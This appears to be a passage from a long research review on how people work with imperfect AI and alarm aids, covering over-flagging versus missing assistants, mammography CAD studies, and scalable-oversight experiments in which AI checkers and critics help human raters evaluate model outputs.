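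Another drawback for annotation is that the aligned model recommends the wrong label when it predicts that an annotator will confidently mislabel an item. This does no harm under the model's assumptions, because the annotator would never have changed her answer. But a real annotator might have looked again if the assistant had recommended a different label, as some Stall Catchers volunteers said they did. The aligned model therefore leaves confident errors uncorrected in order to correct more of the uncertain ones. Before accepting this tradeoff, a designer should measure how often annotators change a confident answer after a flag.

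### Limits on harm and recovery

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes no assumptions about human behaviour. The user limits how often the AI may drop a correct answer that the person already had (harm) and how often it may fail to supply a correct answer that the person missed (failed recovery). The system adjusts itself during the work to stay within both limits.

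1. The person gives a short list of possible answers, with a message if she likes.
2. The AI replies with its own list and message. It keeps an answer from her list if it considers the answer's probability at least 1 − τ, and adds one that she left out if the probability is at least 1 − λ. (This λ is a cut-off and has nothing to do with the effort cost above.)
3. They repeat these steps until she decides to stop.
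4. The system learns the true answer and adjusts τ and λ for the next item.

The user also decides what counts as harm. For example, the limit might protect any correct answer on her current list, or only a correct answer she has kept for two rounds in a row.

The adjustment for harm is

new τ = τ + η × (E − ε), or zero if that is negative

where ε is the limit, η is a step size, and E is 1 if the AI did harm on the item and 0 if it didn't. With a limit of 5% and a step of 0.1, one harm raises τ by 0.095, which makes the AI keep more of the person's answers. Each item without harm lowers τ by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless items to cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate at or below one in 20. The same rule adjusts λ for failed recoveries.

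Noorani and colleagues prove that after T items the rate of harm is at most ε + (1 + η) / (ηT), however the person behaves. With the same limit and step, this bound is 16% after 100 items and about 6% after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for short jobs. The rate is also measured over all items, so if the annotator has the right answer on half of them, a 5% limit allows the AI to drop that answer on 10% of that half.

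In a test, 50 people each saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers for how many of a certain shape it contained. An AI that had analysed a noisy copy of the image replied with its own list. The person then saw the image for another half second and could revise the range. Each person did this for 20 images with one of three assistants, which had different limits.

With the strictest assistant, people whose initial range included the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI had left it out and 5.1% of the time when the AI had included it. With another assistant, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. Images that mislead the AI may also be harder for people, which could explain part of these differences. Comparing the assistants gives more convincing evidence because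 the researchers assigned them at random. People abandoned correct answers more often with the assistant that had the looser harm limit, and recovered fewer missed ones with the assistant that had the looser recovery limit.

The limits apply to the AI's list, not to the final label, and people often failed to pick the right number even when the AI had listed it. The limits may help the team beat the unaided person, but they do not ensure that the team beats the AI.

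The method suits tasks with many possible answers. In Stall Catchers, an AI could satisfy both limits by always listing "stalled" and "flowing", which would give the volunteer no information. The system also needs the true answer after every item, which is a bigger obstacle for annotation because organisers who had those answers wouldn't need annotators. They could update the limits using only hidden items with known answers, but the guarantee would then cover only those items, and would be a fair guide to the rest only if the two groups were similar.

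## How people respond to an assistant that over-flags or misses

To choose an assistant's threshold, or to train it for the team's accuracy, designers have to predict how people will respond to its advice. Most experiments on this question come from research on alarms. Psychologists give people an aid whose errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, then measure how quickly and accurately people work with it.

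### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. His example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. Compliance is acting on the warning when it appears, and reliance is taking no precautions when it doesn't. A Stall Catchers volunteer complies when she calls a flagged vessel stalled, and relies on the assistant when she passes quickly over a vessel with no flag. (This is narrower than the "reliance" in "over-reliance", which covers advice of either kind.)

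Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, describe an ideal user whose compliance with flags depends only on precision, the share of flags that are right. This user's reliance on the absence of a flag depends only on the share of unflagged items that really are negative. The earlier formulas for the ideal criterion agree, since each uses only the chance that a vessel is stalled given its signal.

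The three simulated Stall Catchers assistants differ greatly in these two respects:

| | Flags right, 50% stalled | Silences right, 50% stalled | Flags right, 20% stalled | Silences right, 20% stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 43% | 92% |
| High-TPR | 68% | 92% | 35% | 98% |
| High-TNR | 92% | 68% | 73% | 89% |

An ideal user of the high-TPR assistant would treat its flags with some suspicion and spend little time on unflagged vessels. The time this saves helps offset the time she spends checking false flags. If the false flags also make her doubt the assistant when it doesn't flag a vessel, she loses that saving.

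### False alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of trust are independent. Their 32 students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. The over-flagging alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The alarm prone to misses never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect and saw after each trial whether they had answered correctly.

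| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Over-flagging alarm | Missing alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' on the gauge | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Joystick error before any alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The paper's text gives 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect alarm, but it also says that the perfect alarm's users did better. The table assumes that the text swapped the two figures.)

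The over-flagging alarm reduced compliance, as it should have. Students with this alarm took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alarm, and they still accepted 35% of the false ones. But their joystick control was also worse before any alarm had sounded, even though this alarm never missed a failure. The alarm that missed failures reduced only reliance. Students with this alarm responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. The agreement rates in the paper imply that students answered about 82% of trials correctly with the over-flagging alarm and 89% with the alarm that missed failures. The difference in joystick error between these two groups could be due to chance.

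This is weaker evidence against over-flagging assistants than it looks, because the students were far better at the task than either alarm. Their d' of 3.03 corresponds to about 93% accuracy with a neutral criterion, so an alarm that was right 60% of the time could not help them much. The over-flagging alarm also sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that the students decided slowly after an alarm, which would be unexpected if they had prepared.

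Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without a second task. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids, each shown for two seconds. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") came before each grid. The two cues were equally visible, and students learned after every grid whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted a student's criterion from where it was without cues.

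Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But students relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time and showed no reliance on them when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Students learned about both kinds of error in the same way, so this result is hard to explain by earlier researchers' suggestion that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily than misses.

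The lost reliance did not make the students less accurate. Two of the four sets of cues had the same d' of 1.93 but equal and opposite biases, one toward false alarms and the other toward misses. The students' d' did not differ detectably between these two sets (p = 0.78), though each group had only 15 students.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found no loss of compliance either. Sixty students earned 3 points a second by following a moving box with the mouse. They could click to a second window and earn 100 points if a cart was ready to leave. Four alarm systems with the same sensitivity (d') had false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alerts whichever system they had, and those whose systems missed more carts did not check more often without being prompted. A two-second check would forfeit only 6 points, so responding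 was worthwhile if an alert had more than a 6% chance of being right. More than half of each system's alerts were right. The experiment shows that people tolerate some false alarms when they lose little by checking, but it didn't test heavy over-flagging.

Complementary tuning would face another problem if people preferred aids that err in the same direction as they do. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested this with simulated baggage screening. They used a points system to encourage people to lean towards "yes", towards "no" or neither way, and gave them an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. People did not prefer an aid that shared their leaning. They reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but false alarms and misses did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy. This is reassuring for a designer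 who wants to give cautious annotators an assistant that flags freely, although people may find it easier to set aside a leaning that comes from a points system than one that comes from habit.

### Getting less from an aid than it offers

In most of these experiments, people used the aid poorly whichever errors it made. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students had a sensitivity (d') of 1.46 in their last block with the weaker cues, barely above the 1.41 they had just reached without cues. The cues alone had a d' of 1.93, and by Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the best possible combination of student and cues would have a d' of about 2.2.

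*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compares two explanations for why people use an automated aid inefficiently. They may move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, or they may copy the aid on some items and ignore it on the rest. In two experiments with numerical readings, a mixture of the two fitted people's answers best.

Copying the assistant probably lowers accuracy more than shifting one's criterion only partway. A Stall Catchers volunteer who copied her assistant on a random half of the vessels would score 70.5%, the same as the coin toss described earlier. Moving her criterion halfway to the ideal would give her about 76% with either unbalanced assistant. Copying also puts unchecked false flags into the data, so an over-flagging assistant is a poor match for people who copy often.

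### A search task in which misses did more harm

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, found the opposite of Dixon and colleagues' result. Online workers looked for a perfect T among L-like shapes and reported whether each picture contained one. A simulated AI either drew a box around the shape it identified as a T or drew no box. Without the AI, people were right 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts. In one experiment, the AI's only errors were false boxes for some groups and misses for others.

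| | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy, AI makes only false boxes | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Team accuracy, AI makes only misses | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| Share of false boxes that people rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Share of the AI's misses that people found | 48% | 43% | 37% |

On average, each of the six groups did better than both its AI and unaided people, although the smallest margins could be due to chance. With an AI that was right 70% or 80% of the time, people did considerably better if its errors were false boxes. At 90% accuracy, the type of error made little difference to the total because the AI made few errors.

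False boxes were also easier to deal with. Unaided people were right on about 90% of pictures without a target, so those who ignored the 70%-accurate AI would have rejected about 90% of its false boxes and found 74% of the targets it missed. People using the AI actually rejected 78% of the false boxes and found 48% of the missed targets. The false boxes therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points on the pictures where they appeared, and misplaced trust in the AI when it flagged nothing lowered accuracy by 26 points on the pictures where it missed a target. These workers relied too much on the AI when it flagged nothing, whereas Wiczorek and colleagues' students relied too little on their assistant in that situation.

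Some workers seem to have simply copied the AI. In the group whose AI was 70% accurate and whose only errors were false boxes, five people accepted all or nearly all of the false boxes. In the equivalent group with a 90% accurate AI, 11 people did. More frequent false boxes seemed to keep people alert. When the AI was 90% accurate and made both kinds of error, people rejected 50% of the false boxes if these were a third of the errors, and 89% if they were two-thirds. With the higher share of false boxes, people also found more of the missed targets (44% compared with 26%), but that difference could be due to chance.

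### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, and older versions tended to over-flag. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms. The software marked the site of 16 of the 31 cancers and put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. With the marks, the radiologists identified more of the cancers (42.1%, up from 32.2%) but also recalled more of the healthy cases (23.9%, up from 16.9%).

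These rates give a d' of 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them. The marks made the radiologists more willing to recall patients but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Because 82% of the healthy cases had marks, the presence of a mark alone was almost no evidence of cancer.

In two laboratory experiments, Kunar tested how the timing of software marks affects people. She trained people with no medical background to find cancers in 1,000 mammograms, of which 10% contained one. The software marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place on 20, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy mammograms, so only about one mark in five was on a cancer.

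When the marks appeared with the image, people missed 26% of the cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. When they answered first and could then ask to see the marks, they missed 32% and had a false-alarm rate of 17%. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images. In the second experiment, people missed 21% of the cancers when the marks always appeared after their first answer, compared with 29% when the marks appeared with the image. False-alarm rates did not differ significantly.

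Kunar recommends always showing the marks after a first look, but most of the benefit came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who mistook the wrongly marked spot for a cancer would have counted as finding the real one. Kunar acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests that future studies have people click on the cancer. When the mark was in the right place, people missed more cancers with the delayed marks (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

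The second looks were also short, averaging about 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.25 for the first, and the delay did not raise d' overall. Kunar's participants gave little sign of looking again more carefully after a flag, which is the effect that would best justify a high-TPR assistant. Radiologists might behave differently.

In real screening, the older software seems to have had no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that US radiologists read with CAD to about 130,000 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, overall or in various subgroups of women, according to the research institute's announcement of the results, *Computer-aided detection does not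 improve breast cancer screening* (Kaiser Permanente Washington, 2015). The study did not assign the software at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

Newer AI has done better in reader studies. In the Singapore mammography study described earlier, it made residents more accurate, although the gain for consultants could have been due to chance. The stroke study is a closer comparison because its AI also over-flagged. The readers' rates imply that their d' rose from 1.9 to 2.3, which is about the most that Meyer and Kuchar's formula allows for that AI. About two-thirds of the scans in their test set showed a stroke, whereas about one mammogram in 200 in Lehman and colleagues' data came from a woman with cancer.

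### Why the experiments disagree

Over-flagging assistants also did well in two of the annotation studies. Stall Catchers volunteers improved most with the high-TPR assistant, though this may be due to chance, and annotators marked faces faster with the zealous assistant. The next table lists the circumstances of each experiment that compared over-flagging with missing.

| | Positives | Second task | Feedback after each item | Over-flagging compared with missing |
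|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 50% | Yes | Yes | Lower d', slower responses |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 50% | No | Yes | Similar d' |
| Matzen and colleagues | About 67% | No | No | Higher accuracy, unless the AI was 90% accurate |
| Inkpen and colleagues | 50% | No | Only before the final test | Larger gain, possibly by chance |

One explanation is that some false flags are easier to recognise than others. The workers in Matzen and colleagues' study only had to look at the letter inside the box, while the students in Dixon and colleagues' study had to work out whether a moving needle was within a changing range. Similarly, in the breast-screening study described earlier, second readers corrected far more of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications than about benign masses. Ease of recognition explains how many false flags end up in the data better than it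 explains why people rely on the assistant less. Dixon and colleagues mention an earlier flight simulation with simple red and green gauges, in which frequent false alarms still seemed to reduce both kinds of trust, though the evidence was weak.

Relying less on an assistant can hurt people's performance when they have a second task. Dixon and colleagues' students could not watch the gauge and control the ball at the same time, so every unnecessary look at the gauge hurt their joystick control. Wiczorek and colleagues' students saw every grid for two seconds whatever the cue, so distrusting the green cues took no extra time. Zuniga and colleagues' students also had a second task, but checking was so easy for them that false alarms hardly mattered.

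Feedback may determine whether people trust an assistant too much or too little when it flags nothing. Dixon and colleagues' students knew that the alarm missed failures and saw every error, and they found 95% of the failures it missed. Matzen and colleagues' workers received no feedback and found fewer than half of the missed targets. Without feedback, workers can still spot a false box by looking inside it, but they may never learn that they overlooked an unmarked target. The students were also warned at length about the alarm's errors and were very good at their task, so feedback alone may not explain the difference.

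Of these explanations, the rarity of positives has the least direct evidence, because none of the experiments compared over-flagging with missing at different prevalences. It is still worrying, because if 1% of vessels were stalled, only about 2% of the high-TPR assistant's flags would be right. Students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study stopped relying on green cues when red ones were right 75% of the time, and none of the studies in the table used flags that were nearly always wrong. Rare positives also make people more reluctant to say "yes", so they might reject many of the few correct flags.

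Most annotation resembles Matzen and colleagues' task more than Dixon and colleagues'. The annotator has one job, has to look at every item anyway, and seldom finds out whether she was right. The greater danger is then that she trusts the assistant too much when it doesn't flag an item. This favours an assistant that is nearly always right about the items it doesn't flag, as long as positives are common enough and false flags are easy to recognise. If she also has other work, or each flag takes a long time to check, Dixon and colleagues' warning applies.

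### Display, training and telling people about the bias

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people about an aid's bias helps them use it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students look for mines in sonar images with an aid that was always 83% accurate and had a d' of 2.0. In one block, the aid raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In another, those rates were 24% and 10%. Before each block, half the students heard how often to expect a false alarm and whether the aid would detect more or fewer mines.

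The informed students trusted the aid more, but they weren't significantly better at finding mines. On average, students were right 81% of the time in the block with fewer false alarms and 82% in the block with more. Without an aid, they were right 84% of the time in their second block, up from 70% in their first because of practice.

The information did keep the students' criterion steadier. Uninformed students had a criterion of 1.12 with the aid that raised fewer false alarms and 1.01 with the over-flagging aid, while the informed students' criterion hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the share of images with mines was the same in both blocks. But all the students were far too reluctant to report a mine. When half the images contain mines and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal overall criterion is about zero, so the over-flagging aid had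 moved the uninformed students slightly in the right direction. The published figures also combine flagged and unflagged images, so they can't show whether informed students became better at using either signal.

Warnings can reduce errors if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments with 40 people each, again without medical training. Half read about the benefits of CAD marks and half about the dangers.

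- A mild warning that wrong marks could make people miss cancers had no detectable effect.
- A strong warning told people that the marks were often wrong and that they should ignore them. With cancers on half the mammograms, these people accepted fewer false marks and missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place.
- With cancers on 10% of the mammograms, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

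The strong warning did not significantly reduce misses of unmarked cancers in either experiment that used it, nor did it significantly increase misses of correctly marked ones. The comparison group had read advice to use the marks, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that advice rather than from the warning. An organiser who has to tell annotators to ignore an assistant would do better to remove it.

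Instructions about what to do may work better than descriptions of the AI's errors. Matzen and colleagues told some workers that pictures without a target were the most important to get right. These workers searched unmarked pictures longer. When the AI was 70% accurate, they found 51% of the targets it had missed, compared with 28% for workers whose instructions stressed all pictures equally. In a parallel experiment, warning people specifically that the AI missed targets did not help them find more, and warning them about false boxes did no better than a general warning about errors.

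For an assistant like the high-TPR one, this suggests telling annotators to replay every flagged vessel before accepting the flag, not just warning them that the assistant over-flags. Practice should include false flags in realistic numbers, with the answers shown afterwards. It should also include a few stalls that the assistant missed, because annotators are unlikely to discover such errors on their own. Nobody has tested this combination, and too many planted misses could make annotators distrust the assistant when it doesn't flag a vessel, even though it is nearly always right in those cases.

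How to display flags depends on which errors matter most. If the assistant is meant to catch what people miss, making its flags optional is risky, because Kunar's participants usually chose not to look at them. Showing flags only after the annotator's first answer protects her own judgment and records it for the organisers, but may make her slower to accept a correct flag. If the assistant must also mark where it detects a stall, and the annotator must click where she sees one, the organisers can tell real corrections from lucky ones.

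If the organisers disclose the assistant's bias, they should give separate figures for flags and silences, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference between them. Knocton and colleagues likewise suggest testing whether precision would help people more than error rates do. The organisers could tell a volunteer with the high-TPR assistant that about 68 of every 100 flagged vessels are stalled, and about 8 of every 100 unflagged ones. In the ordinary game, where stalls are less common, those figures would be 35 and 2.

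## Helping human raters check the output of AI models

Developers of AI models depend on annotators too, and usually call them raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted scores. If raters overlook a kind of error, training rewards answers that contain it. Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models, so they can miss the same error again.

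Raters miss more errors as answers get longer and move into subjects the raters don't know. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of these missed errors at OpenAI. They ran an AI critic, a model trained to point out faults, on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the score. Without a critic, second raters lowered the score that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and raters may have believed some false criticisms.

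Researchers call the problem of helping human raters check AI output scalable oversight or amplified oversight. They want an assistant that finds the faults raters miss without introducing its own mistakes into the ratings.

### Splitting the work by the AI's confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and had no particular training in fact-checking.

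The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs returned "accurate", its confidence would be 75%.

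Sentences with a confidence of 62% or less went to the raters, and the checker decided the rest. This method defers at a fixed threshold, without the joint training used in learning to defer.

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker alone | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Raters alone, majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Split by confidence | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |

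(The middle column follows from the other two. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% rather than 80.6% for the raters' majority vote, which is still below the checker. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time.)

The split achieved complementarity (p = 0.012), although the raters were much less accurate than the checker overall. They were also less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than on the others, but their accuracy fell far less than the checker's. Their verdicts corrected a net 30 sentences. The measured gain of 1.6 points is probably a little high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, but a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the checker.

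The rule can't catch errors the checker makes with confidence. By the figures above, the checker was wrong on about 111 of the low-confidence sentences and about 125 of the others, so more than half of its errors were on sentences no rater would see.

### What to show the rater

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help raters with the sentences where it was weaker than they were. They compared unaided raters with nine groups who saw different parts of its output. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of these groups.

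| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

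(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the checker was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong (p < 0.001 for the loss). Adding the checker's confidence score to the full output did not prevent this over-reliance. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused it (p = 0.042). The result for a verdict alone fell just short of significance, so a bare verdict may still be harmful.

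Showing raters quotations without a conclusion helped when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters can read a quotation and reach a different verdict from the checker's. The opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, but they didn't help, perhaps because they were so long that raters ignored them.

How much showing the checker's verdict helps depends on which sentences the raters get. The verdict raises their accuracy by 15 points when the checker is right and lowers it by 16 when it is wrong, so showing it helps only if the checker is right more than about 52% of the time. On the low-confidence sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, so the net benefit was small. If raters responded in the same way on all 1,918 sentences, where the checker was right 87.7% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 11 points. A designer who tests an assistant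 on an ordinary sample could therefore choose a form of help that is nearly useless when the AI handles the easy items and raters get the rest.

The evidence that raters over-rely on the full output is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them most. The improvement with quotations over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after correcting for the fact that nine forms of help were each compared with no help. Quotations did significantly better than the opposing arguments and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other forms of help.

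Some raters were offered double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Without help, they correctly rated 67% of the sentences the checker got wrong, compared with 61% for raters without the bonus. But they still over-relied on the checker when they could see its reasoning and verdicts. Every form of help also made rating slower.

### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues reran the version with quotations so that they could combine several assisted ratings per sentence, and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was 84.5% accurate on the low-confidence sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. They attribute the rise from 89.3% to the quotations (p = 0.001), but the 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, and many of the later raters had practised since then.

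A final round, in which all groups worked at the same time, separates practice from help better:

| Verdicts on the low-confidence sentences | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Later round, quotations | 91.3% |
| Final round, no help | 90.3% |
| Final round, quotations | 90.5% |
| Final round, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters did almost as well without the quotations as with them. The full output now reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Splitting the work helped in both the first and the final round. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", so a designer needs to measure the raters again as they gain experience.

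### Tests on more tasks in 2026

Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind study's two first authors, later led two studies that tried the approach on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on general and expert knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. (This Xu is not the one who wrote the face-marking study.) The AI, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the raters' majority vote and 69.3% for the best confidence rule.

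The gain of 0.4 points is indistinguishable from zero, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. A larger gain was possible, because the raters were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the AI's confidence didn't show which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

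Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. Choosing perfectly between unaided raters and Anthropic's Sonnet on each item would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across the 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing they tried, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better member of the pair. Even that average overstates how well the pairs did, because for each combination they counted whichever rule did best on the test items.

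Raters in both studies also had help. One method showed them the AI's two or three most likely answers with a short argument for each, so that they would have alternatives to its first choice. In the other, the AI divided a question into smaller ones and left the ones it was unsure about to people. The table shows how the accuracy of the raters' majority or most common answer changed in three of these tests.

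| | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, GPT-5-mini (least confident questions only) | +9.9 points | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three answers, Sonnet | −0.8 points | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, Gemini | +2.0 points | +11.5 | −14.4 |

With Sonnet's three answers, raters were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that would miss that they had become much less useful as a check on Sonnet. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answer and the assisted rater's on each item would give about 72% accuracy, compared with 78% for unaided raters.

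Listing alternatives seldom helped raters when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. If another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose it 11% of the time on a lie-detection task and 16% when comparing chatbot replies. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not simply following its ranking. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive than its reasons for the right ones.

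Dividing up the questions failed for other reasons. With GPT-5-mini, it did not help detect deception, because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In the later study, the AI was prompted to explain why each smaller question mattered. But on one dataset the AI had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

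Shi and colleagues collected the ratings for each form of help separately and have no record of assigning raters at random, so some of these changes may reflect differences between the raters. Showing three answers cut accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, but web search may be a simpler explanation for that loss. Sonnet had produced the answers without searching the web, and unaided raters may have searched it.

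Human raters still know things the models don't on these tasks. The correlation between raters' errors and models' errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's, so a person was a better source of second opinions than another model. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected one that involved finding hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%. People have less to add on tasks like that, and even on the harder ones, nobody in these studies found a dependable rule for using what raters know. The raters were members of the public, and experts might add more.

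### Critics that find real and invented faults

An AI critic has the same tradeoff as an assistant that flags blood vessels. If it lists more problems, it is more likely to include the real one, but it also reports more problems that are trivial or don't exist.

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Inserting known bugs made critiques easier to judge, because contractors could check whether a critique mentioned the bug.

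To adjust the balance without retraining, the researchers changed how they picked the final critique:

1. The critic begins a comment by quoting a piece of the code, and writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the best two stay.
3. The critic adds another comment to each in the same way, for four rounds in all, which produces 28 critiques of different lengths.
4. The system chooses the critique with the highest value of *reward score + b × number of comments*, where b is a bonus the researchers set.

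Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with four comments scores 1.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.2 makes the totals 2.4 and 2.5, which puts the longer critique first. Raising the bonus b therefore works much like lowering a detector's threshold. McAleese and colleagues tried settings of b that gave an average of two to five comments. They couldn't say which was best for training, because comparing them properly would have meant collecting new ratings and training a new model for each.

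In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The resulting critiques covered serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own, and much more fully than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. For a given coverage of real problems, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, and a high-recall assistant relies on this division of labour.

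This earlier work dealt with short pieces of code and models from 2024. By late 2025, OpenAI had a much more capable reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. According to ZenML's summary of their work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned the reviewer for precision over recall so that developers wouldn't lose trust in it because of false alarms. Developers at OpenAI made changes after 52.7% of its comments.

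The change of direction makes sense if a busy programmer needs several minutes to check each comment, whereas McAleese and colleagues' contractors were already spending about 50 minutes on each critique. But the 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, since code authors may ignore a correct comment or act on a trivial one, and it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reported that 80% of reactions to the reviewer were positive, but that developers may rely on it too much. If they stop looking for bugs themselves, they are likely to miss the ones that a reviewer tuned for precision doesn't mention.

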